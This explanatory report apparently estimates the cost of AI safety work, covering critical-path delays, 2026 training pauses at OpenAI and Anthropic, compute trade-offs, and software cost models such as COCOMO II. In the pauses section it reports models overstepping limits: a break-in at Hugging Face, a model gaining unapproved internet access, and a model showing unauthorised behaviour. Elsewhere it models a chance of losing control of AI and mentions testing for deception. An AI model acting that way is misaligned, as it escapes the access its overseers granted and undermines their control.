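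Even $36,000 is small compared with the $100 million or more that training a frontier model can cost. But developers test a model repeatedly during training, and running the full set with eight repeats on 20 saved versions of one model would cost about $710,000. These figures are mostly based on the prices outsiders pay for access to models, so a developer running its own model would probably pay less. Monitoring the evaluations would add to the cost. OpenAI monitors evaluations in which its most capable models use tools, and at the average overhead of 20 percent, $710,000 of inference would cost about $850,000.

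## The cost of delay and of compute taken from other uses

Work delays a release only if it is on the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the finish date. Other work can run late, up to a point, without moving that date. A filter that takes thousands of person-hours to build may therefore not delay a release at all, while a review by two people can delay it by a week.

### Effort and delay in one schedule

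The schedule below is invented. Launch preparation is ordinary product work, such as setting up servers and prices.

| Step | Days | People | Can start after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish training the model | 30 | 20 | Day 0 |
| Launch preparation | 50 | 8 | Day 0 |
| Build a weapons filter | 35 | 6 | Day 0 |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 14 | 4 | Training |
| Fix the problems found | 10 | 3 | Tests |
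| Final safety review | 5 | 2 | Fixes and filter |

The longest chain, through training, tests, fixes and review, takes 30 + 14 + 10 + 5 = 59 days. Without the four safety steps, launch preparation would finish last and the release would come on day 50. The safety steps therefore delay the release by 9 days, although those on the longest chain take 29 days.

The filter takes 210 of the 306 person-days spent on safety. It doesn't delay the release, and wouldn't unless it ran more than 19 days late. The final review takes only 10 person-days, but dropping it would bring the release forward by five days.

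Delays estimated separately for each safety measure don't add up to the total delay, either. Dropping the tests and fixes would save all 9 days, because launch preparation would then finish last. Dropping only the review would save 5 days. Those savings sum to 14 days, but dropping all the safety measures would save only 9.

Extra people help only if they shorten a step on the critical path. Doubling the filter team would leave the release on day 59. Doubling the test team might not help either, because a test in which an AI agent works for five days takes five days however many people watch it. New testers also need training, usually from the people who would otherwise be running the tests. Extra chips could help more by letting the company run several tests at once. But even cutting testing from 14 days to 3 would bring the release forward by only 9 days, because launch preparation would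 not finish until day 50.

### Nine months, then three

The human-feedback training that Leike describes in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* consists mostly of steps that must be done in sequence. Each step usually needs some debugging and repetition, and a week's delay in any step can delay the whole process by a week.

OpenAI shortened the critical path by reusing code and data, which cut the process from about nine months for GPT-3 to three months. But Leike expects more capable models to need new methods, and a schedule copied from the last model would leave no time to invent them. For example, he would want other AI systems to help evaluate the answers, and developers were still building the tools for that when he wrote.

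He also expected delay to matter for AI systems that do alignment research, even though those systems don't compete for customers. If alignment falls behind capabilities, developers have to slow down or pause, which he thought would be very hard to coordinate. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed part of their own work.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

In August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. It cited both its models' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have critical cyberattack skills. Constantin reports that the company spent the two weeks strengthening its research systems and testing them with simulated attacks. Its largest planned training run remained on hold, while smaller training jobs and evaluations continued. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down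 Its AI Training*, adds that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety. The two-week figure therefore covers only one of the stoppages, and many of the company's people and chips kept working during it.

OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1 (*Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI, 2026). This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. According to a Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers kept running, so the pause didn't interrupt existing sales. But OpenAI abandoned the affected training run and planned a new one. If the old run had already taken 20 days and the new one had to repeat all of it, an 11-day pause would make the model 31 days late.

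On September 28, OpenAI said it was holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The company released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Because GPT-6.1 never came out, the length of the delay is hard to measure. For customers, it lasted until they could buy something at least as useful, which may well have been GPT-6.2.

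On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In August, the company had said it didn't need to slow down. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the decision. Anthropic kept selling its current models. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from capability teams to safety work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

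Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the six-week pause is due to safety. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later training stages anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. But even a genuine pause can overlap with an ordinary delay. If the run couldn't have started for another two weeks anyway, safety would account for four of the six weeks.

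### Why six weeks might mean two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

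In the calculation, one pretraining run starts late while the rest of the company's research continues, which probably explains most of the gap. Researchers can keep experimenting with existing models, use the waiting chips for other work, and apply what they learn to the January run. The late start holds up only the research that needed the new model.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found something similar using the group's latest model. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) They studied Amodei's proposal that a developer wait before using each new frontier model for its own AI research. Research continues during the wait because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. Even so, they found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

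A 14-day wait can have a larger effect than a six-week delay because it applies to one model after another. It also interrupts the loop in which each model helps build the next. Lifland estimates that 14-day waits throughout this period would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. All these estimates depend on a model of a process that nobody has observed, and Lifland notes that the medians for longer waits come from wide ranges.

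Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial, because US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with the estimate of 2 to 3 days. A company with a three-month lead could lose nearly half of it in a six-week delay, even if the capabilities in question arrive almost as soon as they otherwise would.

### Counting a delay once

At least four things can be measured when a developer waits.

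| Measure | What it counts | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Idle staff and chips | Paid resources that produce nothing during the delay | Person-hours, GPU-hours |
| Lost revenue | Sales the developer would have made during the delay, less the cost of serving those customers | Money |
| Lost competitive position | Later sales that go to rivals who gained ground | Money, or weeks of lead |
| Slower capability growth | How much later AI reaches a given level | Days |

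Adding all of them would count some costs twice. Suppose a company delays a model by six weeks, and a manager lists the following costs, all invented:

- $30 million in rent for chips that stand idle
- $80 million in sales lost during the six weeks
- $120 million in sales lost over the next year, as customers who left for a rival stay there
- $200 million off the company's market value

The list adds up to $430 million, but the delay costs the company $200 million. The company has already leased the chips, so it pays the $30 million with or without the delay. The lost sales already include the income the chips would have helped produce. The fall in market value is investors' estimate of those same lost sales, $80 million plus $120 million. The rent would become an extra cost only if the company had to extend the lease by six weeks to finish the training run, which would bring the total to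 $230 million.

Staff time can also be double-counted. If 100 of Anthropic's transferred employees work 40 hours a week on safety for six weeks, they contribute 24,000 person-hours. The estimate can count those hours as safety labour or as labour lost to capability research, but not as both, because the employees work each hour only once.

Competitive position overlaps with revenue because a lead is worth money largely for the later sales it brings in. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, describes the pressure on developers to outpace competitors and to keep customers from switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and which can be cheaper to run. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. An estimate can include both revenue and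 lead without counting the same sales twice if it gives one figure for sales lost during the delay and another for sales lost afterwards.

Adding up individual companies' losses also overstates the industry's loss when customers switch between companies. If a customer moves from OpenAI to Anthropic during a pause, Anthropic gains the sale that OpenAI loses, and the industry as a whole may lose very little.

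Slower capability growth is best reported in days of delay rather than converted to money. For the company, the delay matters mostly through its effect on sales and competitive position, which the estimate already includes. The AI Futures Project sees the delay as a benefit because the group wants more time to make AI safe.

### Taking compute from customers or from research

When a developer has no spare chips, every GPU-hour for safety comes from some other use. The value of that other use is the opportunity cost, and it can vary widely even when the price of a GPU-hour is the same. Gan, an economist, compares taking extra safety compute from chips used to serve customers with taking it from chips used for capability research.

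In the model, a developer starts out using 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. Total compute doubles every six months. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating coding to outperforming top experts, and there is a 75 percent chance that people lose control of it during that time. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not from data, and Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 percent chance. A regulator tries to reduce that risk without delaying any capability by more than 12 months or taking more than a set amount of service from customers. In the main case, that limit is 11.5 percent of the service they would have received in the 18 months.

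If all the extra compute comes from serving customers, every new capability still arrives on time. Gan assumes that the value of service rises with the square root of the compute behind it, so losing 11.5 percent of that value means cutting customers' share of all compute from 45 percent to 35.2 percent (45 × 0.885²). Safety's share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent. Gan also assumes that half of the original safety learning needs no dedicated compute and that the rest grows with the square root of safety's share, so nearly tripling the share speeds up learning by only about 36 percent.

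Taking the compute from capability research slows progress. Research speed also varies with the square root of compute, so halving research's share reduces its speed by about 29 percent and lengthens the 18 months to 22.1. This 4.1-month delay would be 7.5 months if the developer's stock of chips weren't growing. For small cuts, each percentage point taken from research adds about 0.11 months, or a little over three days.

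Slower research also harms customers, because better models reach them later. They may have to wait longer, too, for the chips that research no longer needs after the 18 months. The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of compute into safety, starting from the 14.8 percent share. "Risk removed" is the reduction in cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly risk, and "service lost" is in units of Gan's own index.

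| Source of the extra point | Risk removed | Service lost | Risk removed per unit of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Research, if customers can use all the freed chips | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Research, if customers can't use any of them | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking the percentage point of compute from research removes 25 percent more risk than taking it from customers, because safety researchers also get more time before each capability arrives. If customers can use all the freed chips, though, the delay deprives them of a large improvement in service, and taking the compute from customers sacrifices less service for the same reduction in risk. The two options break even when customers can use 63.5 percent of all compute after the 18 months, and below that level taking it from research sacrifices less. These service losses already include the effect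 of waiting for better models, so a separate charge for late releases would count that loss twice.

At the main budget, the timing of safety work matters more than which use the compute is taken from. Devoting a constant 14.8 percent of compute to safety, taken from customers, lowers the risk from 75 to about 58 percent. Gan's best schedule that takes compute only from customers starts with more than a third of compute in safety and returns to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. It lowers the risk to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in the less pessimistic case. Early safety work protects against more of the danger ahead, and it takes less from customers while models are weaker and there are fewer chips. Allowing the schedule to take compute from research as well lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

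The break-even point is much less stable. Customers can use at most 95 percent of compute in this model, because 5 percent is reserved for safety. If the break-even point is above 95 percent, research is therefore the cheaper source of compute, whatever happens to the freed chips.

| Change from the main case | Break-even point | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Depends on the freed chips |
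| The 18 months become 9 or 36 | About 61% | Depends on the freed chips |
| Research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% | Research |
| Customers can lose 34.5% of their service | 106.5% | Research |
| Value of service grows with the fourth root of compute | 239.9% | Research |
| Value of service grows almost in proportion to compute (power 0.75) | 42.9% | Customers |

The choice of root in the last two rows reflects an assumption about how quickly extra service loses its value, and changing it alone can reverse the answer. The risk figures are even less well supported. Gan sets the productivity of safety research by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The main case also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. In one variant where the danger continues, the chosen policy leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe, although continuing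 danger hardly changes the break-even point.

The model covers a single developer whose stock of chips stays the same whatever the policy, and it represents the developer's rivals by a fixed deadline. It measures service with an index, not revenue, so it can't be used to estimate the alignment tax in dollars.

Gan applies the result to Anthropic. According to the company's share-offering documents, paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 73 percent for everything else. Gan concludes that extra safety compute should come from capability research, because research is the cheaper source in every case once its share passes 64 percent. Anthropic also says in the filing that demand has historically exceeded capacity, which suggests that customers were already getting less compute than they wanted to buy. But the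 73 percent includes free users, Anthropic's own use of its models and some safety work. If those uses took more than 9 of the 73 points, capability research's share would be below 64 percent, and the cheaper source could again depend on whether customers could use the freed chips.

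## How software cost models predict effort

A company deciding whether to build a safety measure needs to estimate the cost beforehand, because it can only work out the actual cost from time records and chip logs after building it. Software companies face the same problem when they bid for contracts. Since the 1970s, researchers have designed cost models to help them, which are formulas or procedures that predict effort from features of a project.

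### Four ways to estimate

The most common method is to ask people who have done similar work. Trendowicz, Münch and Jeffery (2008), in *State of the Practice in Software Effort Estimation*, surveyed ten software organisations and found that nine used human judgement. They report that experts typically reach a figure in a structured group process such as the Delphi method, in which experts submit estimates separately, a facilitator sends everyone a summary, and the experts then revise their figures. This can take a lot of time. Menzies, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Negative Results for Software Effort Estimation*, describe a study that put 40 experts through three three-hour sessions, a total of 48 working days. At an AI developer, the people best able to estimate safety work are probably the ones doing it, so estimating would take time away from that work.

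Estimating by analogy starts from a finished project. If a filter for weapons requests took 1,600 person-hours, a company might budget 3,200 for a filter for cyberattack requests that has to cover twice as many topics. But someone has to judge whether twice as many topics will take twice the effort, since the team could perhaps reuse half the code. The method also needs data on past projects, and Trendowicz and colleagues found that companies typically had data on no more than ten. One company had data on around 600, but the data had too many gaps and inconsistencies to be used for estimation.

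For a bottom-up estimate, the company lists the tasks, estimates the effort each one needs and adds up the results. For the invented release schedule described earlier, the four safety steps add up to 306 person-days, including 210 for the weapons filter. Colleagues can check the estimate easily because they can dispute one line and accept the rest. But it leaves out any task nobody thought of. If the testers find a flaw that forces the team to rebuild half the filter, the project needs another 105 person-days.

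A parametric model estimates effort with a formula instead of a task list. The company enters the project's expected size and ratings of factors such as the programmers' experience. Calibration sets the formula's constants to values that fit the records of finished projects.

Researchers have not found one method that clearly predicts effort best. Shepperd and MacDonell (2012), in *Evaluating prediction systems in software project estimation*, cite a review of 15 studies that compared formal models with experts. The models did better in five studies, the experts did better in five, and the other five found no difference. A review of 20 studies compared analogy with regression, a statistical method for fitting formulas to data. Analogy did better in nine studies, regression did better in seven, and neither did better in four. Menzies and colleagues suggest combining methods, which adds little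 work when one of them is a formula that takes seconds to run.

### The COCOMO II formula

The best-known parametric model, the Constructive Cost Model (COCOMO), grew out of a complaint about expert judgement. According to Menzies and colleagues, a manager at the American aerospace company TRW told the engineer Barry Boehm in 1976 that he had just signed software proposals with budgets of over $50 million. The best available experts had agreed on the figures, but nobody could explain why the cost was $50 million instead of $30 million or $100 million. Boehm's team combined TRW's expertise and project records in a formula, and he published a broader version as COCOMO in 1981.

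COCOMO II is a later version. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) gives this formula:

*effort = A × sizeᴱ × M₁ × M₂ × … × M₁₇*

| Part | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Thousands of lines of new code, plus an allowance for code adapted from elsewhere | 50 |
| A | Person-months for an average project of 1,000 lines | 2.94 |
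| E | How fast effort grows with size; above 1, each line costs more in a larger project | 1.10 |
| M₁ to M₁₇ | Effort multipliers for features such as complexity, programmers' ability and required reliability | 1.00 each |
| Effort | Person-months of development work | About 217 |

The exponent E equals 0.91 plus 0.01 times the sum of five scores, which cover how familiar this kind of project is, how flexible the requirements are, how many risks the team has settled early, how well the people involved work together, and how mature the company's processes are. If the scores add up to 19, E is 1.10. Each effort multiplier is 1.00 for an ordinary project. The complexity multiplier runs from 0.73 for very simple programs to 1.74 for extremely complex ones.

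For 50,000 lines of code, the estimate is 2.94 × 50^1.10, or about 217 person-months. This assumes ordinary reliability, where a failure would cause moderate losses that are easy to recover. If a failure could endanger human life, the manual rates required reliability as very high and sets its multiplier at 1.26, which raises the estimate to 274 person-months. The extra assurance therefore takes about 57 person-months, or roughly 8,500 person-hours at 150 hours a month.

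A second formula in the manual converts effort into calendar time. It gives 20.3 months for the ordinary version and 21.9 for the very reliable one, so 26 percent more work lengthens the schedule by only about 8 percent. This requires the company to enlarge the team from an average of about 11 people to between 12 and 13.

This is the same subtraction that defines the alignment tax, with the ordinary version as the baseline. The result depends heavily on the size estimate. If the program turns out to need 65,000 lines, the ordinary version takes 290 person-months, more than the original estimate for the very reliable one. The extra effort for assurance also rises, from 57 to 75 person-months, because the multiplier applies to the effort for the whole program.

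The 26 percent is an average effect across projects. The USC Center for Software Engineering set the model's constants using data from 161 projects, and it recommends that each company recalibrate at least the constant A from its own records. The multiplier also depends on how the company measures program size. A table in *GSAW Evening Session* (2024), a presentation by the Boehm CSSE, the non-profit centre that now maintains COCOMO, gives the same reliability rating a multiplier of 1.38 when size is measured in function points. Function points are a weighted count of a program's types of input, output, query and data file.

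### Putting a price on security

COCOMO II has no multiplier for security. Security work is probably closer than reliability work to what an AI safety team does, since security and safety teams both have to plan for people who are trying to make the system fail. *The Impact of Software Security Practices on Development Effort* (Venson, 2019) lists several attempts to estimate how much effort security adds. The last column applies each model's "high" security rating to the 217 person-months in the example.

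| Model | Multiplier at "high" | Multiplier at its top rating | Basis | Person-months added at "high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCOMO II security extension | 1.27 | 1.75 | Expert estimates, not validated | 59 |
| COSECMO | 1.2–1.8 | 8.8–32 | Expert estimates, not validated | 43–174 |
| Secure operating-system model | 1.25–1.5 | 3.0–3.75 | Expert estimates and a case study | 54–109 |
| Weapon-systems model | 1.87 | 1.87 | Expert estimates and 73 data points | 189 |

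The models define "high" differently, so some of the spread reflects different amounts of security. Still, the only model in the table with a sizeable set of project data has the highest figure at that rating, slightly above the top of COSECMO's range. This is weak evidence, because weapons software may be unusually expensive to secure.

COSECMO, an extension of COCOMO II, ties its ratings to the evaluation assurance levels of the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying secure products. Level 3 adds 20 to 80 percent to the effort, level 4 adds 50 to 200 percent, and so on up to level 7, which adds 781 to 3,125 percent. Each level adds 2.5 times as much effort as the one below, and the top of each range is four times the bottom. Data from real projects would be unlikely to follow such a regular pattern, so it looks as if someone chose the figures for one level and extended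 them upwards by a fixed ratio. For the example project, level 7 would add between 1,700 and 6,800 person-months, a range too wide to plan with.

Very high assurance can cost more than the software itself. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs can do), wrote a machine-checked mathematical proof that its code meets its specification. The proof took more labour than the code, so the total effort was more than twice that of the code alone. COCOMO II's multiplier of 1.26 for life-critical software is too low for such projects. Some of the labour went into tools and methods that later proofs could reuse, and a company has to decide whether to charge all of that to the first project.

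Venson also surveyed 808 members of a software security group on LinkedIn, of whom 110 gave complete answers. In new development, security took a median of 20 percent of the effort. If all of that effort was extra, security added a quarter to the cost of the rest of the work (20 ÷ 80), which is close to the "high" rating in the first row of the table. But the respondents' security work included reviews and coding standards, which also catch ordinary bugs, so some of it was a joint cost. In more than 40 percent of the projects, some of the security work was unplanned, so an estimate made at the start would have missed it.

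In *Secure Software Development Levels and Costs* (Boehm and Venson, 2020), a panel of security practitioners estimated how much more effort the most rigorous practices take than the least rigorous. Seventeen people took part in the first round and fourteen in the second.

| Group of practices | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and design | 1.5 times | 1.96 times |
| Coding and tools | 1.4 times | 2.05 times |
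| Testing and review | 1.75 times | 2.56 times |
| **All three multiplied together** | **3.7 times** | **10.3 times** |

A few very high answers raised the means, and multiplying three groups together widened the gap between means and medians. The panel also estimated how much the most extensive security features would enlarge a program, with a median answer of 67.5 percent and a mean of 91.4 percent. With both effects included, the 217-person-month project would take about 1,400 person-months using the medians and about 4,600 using the means, so the choice of average alone changes the estimate by a factor of more than three.

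Boehm and Venson planned to combine the panel's figures with data from real projects. Venson, Clark and Boehm extended the research in *The effects of required security on software development effort* (2024). The plans for COCOMO III include a rating for required security.

### How to tell whether a model is accurate

Researchers test a cost model by comparing its estimates with the actual effort spent on finished projects. The relative error of an estimate is the gap between estimated and actual effort, divided by actual effort. If a model predicts 80 person-months for a project that takes 100, the relative error is 20 percent. The mean relative error is the average over all the projects in the test. Another common measure, Pred(25), is the share of estimates within 25 percent of actual effort.

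Mean relative error favours models that underestimate. An estimate that is too low can't be wrong by more than 100 percent, since effort can't be negative, but an estimate that is too high can be wrong by any percentage. Shepperd and MacDonell give an example with two errors of 90 units. Estimating 100 for a project that takes 10 gives a relative error of 900 percent, while estimating 10 for a project that takes 100 gives only 90 percent.

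Three invented projects show how this can lead a company to choose the wrong model. Effort is in person-months.

| Project | Actual effort | Model A's estimate | Model A's relative error | Model B's estimate | Model B's relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 30 | 200% | 5 | 50% |
| Medium | 50 | 55 | 10% | 25 | 50% |
| Large | 100 | 90 | 10% | 50 | 50% |
| **Total effort, mean error** | **160** | **175** | **73%** | **80** | **50%** |

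Model B has the lower mean relative error, although it predicts half the actual effort for every project. A company that relied on it would set aside 80 person-months for 160 person-months of work. Model A badly overestimates the small project but comes within 10 percent on the other two, and its total is only 15 person-months too high. Pred(25) ranks the models correctly here, with 67 percent for Model A and zero for Model B.

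Shepperd and MacDonell recommend standardised accuracy, which compares a model's average error with that of random guessing. The error is the gap between estimated and actual effort, regardless of whether the estimate was too high or too low. It averages 11.7 person-months for Model A and 26.7 for Model B. A random guess for a project is the actual effort of another project picked at random. For these three projects, random guesses are wrong by 60 person-months on average.

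*standardised accuracy = (1 − model's average gap ÷ average gap from guessing) × 100*

Model A scores 81 and Model B scores 56, on a scale where 100 is perfect and zero is no better than guessing. Shepperd and MacDonell reanalyzed a study of telecoms projects that Shepperd had earlier helped conduct. The two models it compared scored −3 and −17, so both were worse than guessing. The first had looked slightly better than guessing by mean relative error, which was 84 percent for the model and 86 percent for guessing.

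A model with a low score can still be useful. If all of a company's safety projects take between 90 and 110 person-months, a random guess will be close, and even a model accurate enough for budgeting could score near zero.

None of these accuracy measures can detect whether a team changed the project to fit the estimate. Trendowicz and colleagues note that companies cut the functionality and quality of underestimated projects to stay within plan. Suppose a safety team budgets 50 person-months for tests that need 80, and stops when the budget runs out. The relative error is zero, and if someone later calibrates a model on that project, the next estimate will also leave out the effort for the missing tests.

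### Inputs that don't fit AI safety work

Some of COCOMO's inputs, such as team experience, staff turnover and schedule pressure, apply to a safety team unchanged. Size, the input that matters most, is much harder to apply.

A filter that reads a conversation, returns a decision and keeps a log has one input, one output and one data file. The average weights in the COCOMO II manual are 4 function points for an input, 5 for an output and 10 for a data file, for a total of 19. At the manual's rate of 53 lines of Java per function point, the filter would need about 1,000 lines of code and about three person-months. The count would be the same whether the filter caught half of all dangerous requests or 99.9 percent of them. Raising the catch rate that far mostly involves collecting examples, training the filter and attacking it to find weaknesses, which adds little code to the finished product.

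COCOMO II normally leaves test programs out of a project's size unless the team develops them as carefully as the product. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the test is the product, so an estimator would have to count it. Even then, code size could understate the effort, because a short script can launch a test that takes experts weeks to design and interpret.

AI-written code makes size even less informative about effort. Daily code per engineer at Anthropic rose eightfold. With an exponent of 1.10, COCOMO II would estimate that the larger amount took almost ten times as much labour, although it was still one engineer's work for one day.

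The formula also assumes the team knows what it has to build. Boehm CSSE describes the typical COCOMO III project as having requirements "frozen" at the start of each iteration and an acceptance step at the end. A safety team can work this way when it adapts an established filter to a new model, but not when it is trying to find out whether a model is hiding its intentions, because nobody knows what a finished solution would look like or how to recognise one.

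Research may also fail, and a model calibrated on successful projects leaves out the effort spent on failures. Suppose each attempt to build a reliable test for deception takes 40 person-months and has a one in four chance of working. If the attempts are independent and the company keeps trying, it will spend 160 person-months on average before it succeeds. A model based only on the successful attempts would predict 40. Even with a budget of 160 person-months, the company would fail to build a working test about 32 percent of the time. For work like this, a range of effort with a probability of success is more useful than a single figure.

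COCOMO II predicts labour and calendar time but not GPU-hours, which need a separate estimate. It also covers only development. USC-CSE's *Costing the Development of Secure Systems* (2004) warns that pure software models leave out costs that are critical to security, such as training and licences, as well as the cost of operating and maintaining the system. Running a safeguard that checks every answer a model gives could easily cost more than building it.

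AI assistance may affect the formula's constants as well as its inputs. In February 2024, Boehm CSSE was still asking whether COCOMO III should include AI assistance as a separate factor, and noted that nobody had updated the model and calibrated it to new data for 24 years. A presentation at the International Council on Systems Engineering's 2024 symposium (INCOSE, 2024) lists the parts of the formula that AI assistants may change, including the multipliers for reliability, complexity and staff ability, and the constants A and B (B is the 0.91 in the exponent). A safety team that adopted the formula today would therefore have to recalibrate it using recent projects, but few teams have finished many projects with the AI agents they now use.

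## How accurate cost models are at companies they were not calibrated on

A company that adopts a published cost model also adopts constants calibrated on other companies' projects. In the 1980s, several researchers tested how accurate such models are at other companies. The best-known test, Kemerer's *An Empirical Validation of Software Cost Estimation Models* (1986), used records of 15 finished projects from a computer consulting firm. The projects were data-processing systems, mostly written in the business language COBOL, and averaged about 200,000 lines of code.

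Kemerer ran four models on the projects. COCOMO and SLIM, a commercial model, start from the number of lines of code. The other two, Function Points and ESTIMACS, use inputs that a company can estimate earlier in a project. Without calibration, the average relative errors ranged from 85 to 772 percent, and many fell between 500 and 600 percent. Errors above 100 percent have to be overestimates. If a project took 100 person-months, an error of 550 percent means the model predicted 650.

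Function Points and ESTIMACS had the smaller errors. Kemerer thought this was probably because their designers, like the firm, had worked with business data processing.

He then calibrated each model by fitting a straight line between its estimates and the actual effort. The best model now accounted for 88 percent of the variation in effort among the 15 projects, and the models' ranking changed, with COCOMO and SLIM fitting better than the other two. A model's estimates can be far off and still be easy to correct. For example, if a model predicts 600, 1,200 and 3,000 person-months for projects that took 100, 200 and 500, every estimate is 500 percent too high, but dividing by six makes all three exact.

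The 88 percent probably overstates how well the fitted line would predict a new project, because it measures the fit to the same 15 projects that Kemerer used to draw the line. He also counted the lines of code in finished programs, while a firm that is still planning a program has to guess that number.

### A company's own records or everyone else's

Some researchers concluded that a company should build cost models only from its own projects. Kitchenham, Mendes and Travassos point out in *Protocol for Systematic Review of Within- and Cross-Company Estimation Models* that this assumes the company can collect enough data. If it can't, it needs a cross-company model and will want to know how much accuracy it gives up.

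Their review, *Cross versus Within-Company Cost Estimation Studies* (2007), found ten papers that compared the two kinds of model, seven of them with independent results. *Cross- vs. within-company cost estimation studies revisited* (Mendes, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2014) extended the search to 2013 and found eleven more papers, nine of them with independent results. *Guidelines for the Search Strategy to Update Systematic Literature Reviews* (Wohlin, Felizardo and colleagues, 2020) combined that extension with two repeat searches, which added four papers the extension had missed. It counted each result separately because one paper can report several.

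| Review | What it counted | Within-company better | No significant difference | Cross-company better | Mixed or inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchenham and colleagues | 7 papers | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mendes and colleagues | 9 papers | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Wohlin and colleagues, later papers only | 23 results from 15 papers | 9 | 9 | 2 | 3 |

Models built on a company's own data clearly outperform cross-company models more often than they underperform them, but the two kinds perform similarly about as often. Kitchenham and colleagues called their evidence inconclusive and warned that cross-company models would work poorly for some companies. MacDonell and Shepperd reviewed the same question separately in *Comparing local and global software effort estimation models* and found no strong evidence in favor of either kind.

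A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that the two models are equally accurate. Suppose a company has 12 finished projects, and its own model is wrong by 20 person-months on average while the cross-company model is wrong by 30. With so few projects, a statistical test could easily fail to distinguish that gap from chance, even though it would matter to a manager. This may explain the main pattern Mendes and colleagues found, that studies with a significant difference had larger sets of within-company projects.

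The 2007 review found nearly the opposite. Every study in it that had fewer than 20 projects from the single company and used leave-one-out validation found the company's own model significantly more accurate. In leave-one-out validation, a researcher sets one project aside, calibrates the model on the rest, predicts the missing project, and repeats this for each project. This gives the company's own model information that no manager could have had. To predict the third of 15 projects, for example, the model is calibrated on the other 14, 12 of which came later. Very few studies have split the projects by date instead. A small set of projects may also be unusually uniform, which would make each one easy to predict from the others.

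The choice of validation method can reverse a result. Shepperd and MacDonell describe a study of software defects whose conclusions reversed when other researchers repeated it with a better way of holding out projects for testing.

Emilia Mendes, who worked on both reviews, also wrote or co-wrote at least 10 of the 25 papers the searches found. So fewer groups have checked the question than the number of papers suggests, though this is no reason to distrust the papers.

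### Picking outside projects that look similar

Mendes and colleagues found some evidence that a bigger sample doesn't make estimates more accurate, and they advise choosing outside projects for their quality and similarity. The simplest way to choose similar projects is a nearest-neighbour filter. Suppose a company is planning a 20,000-line Java program with an experienced team, and it has bought records of 500 outside projects. The filter measures how much each one differs from the planned project in size, language and team experience, and the company calibrates the model on the ten closest.

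Turhan and Mendes tried such a filter on 125 web projects from eight companies. After filtering, seven of the eight cross-company models gave estimates competitive with the companies' own. But some of the filtered estimates were less accurate than the median effort, which requires no model.

Another filter, TEAK, groups similar projects into a tree and discards the branches where effort varies most, on the theory that such variation is mostly noise. According to *Bellwethers* (2017), TEAK beat linear regression, neural networks and ordinary analogy in an earlier test. Discarding those branches looks risky for unusual work, because if similar projects really do vary a lot in effort, the filter removes evidence that an estimate could be far off.

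Filtering can compare projects only on what the records contain. Two projects may match in size, language and team experience even though one company requires three approvals for every change and the other requires none. The outside project would then be a poor guide to cost.

### Learning a conversion factor

In *How to Make Best Use of Cross-Company Data in Software Effort Estimation?*, Minku and Yao (2014) assume that companies differ in productivity and try to learn the difference. In their illustration, a project that takes company B 500 person-hours takes company A 600, and one that takes B 2,000 takes A 2,400. Company A can therefore use B's cost model if it multiplies every estimate by 1.2.

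In practice, A has to learn the factor from its own finished projects. The first one sets it directly, as actual effort divided by the outside model's estimate. Each later project nudges it:

*new factor = 0.1 × (actual effort ÷ outside estimate) + 0.9 × old factor*

The figures below are invented, with effort in person-hours.

| Finished project | Outside model's estimate | Actual effort | Ratio | Factor afterwards |
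|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 500 | 600 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Second | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1.50 | 1.23 |
| Third | 2,000 | 2,200 | 1.10 | 1.217 |

If the outside model predicts 3,000 person-hours for a fourth project, the company budgets 3,000 × 1.217, or about 3,650.

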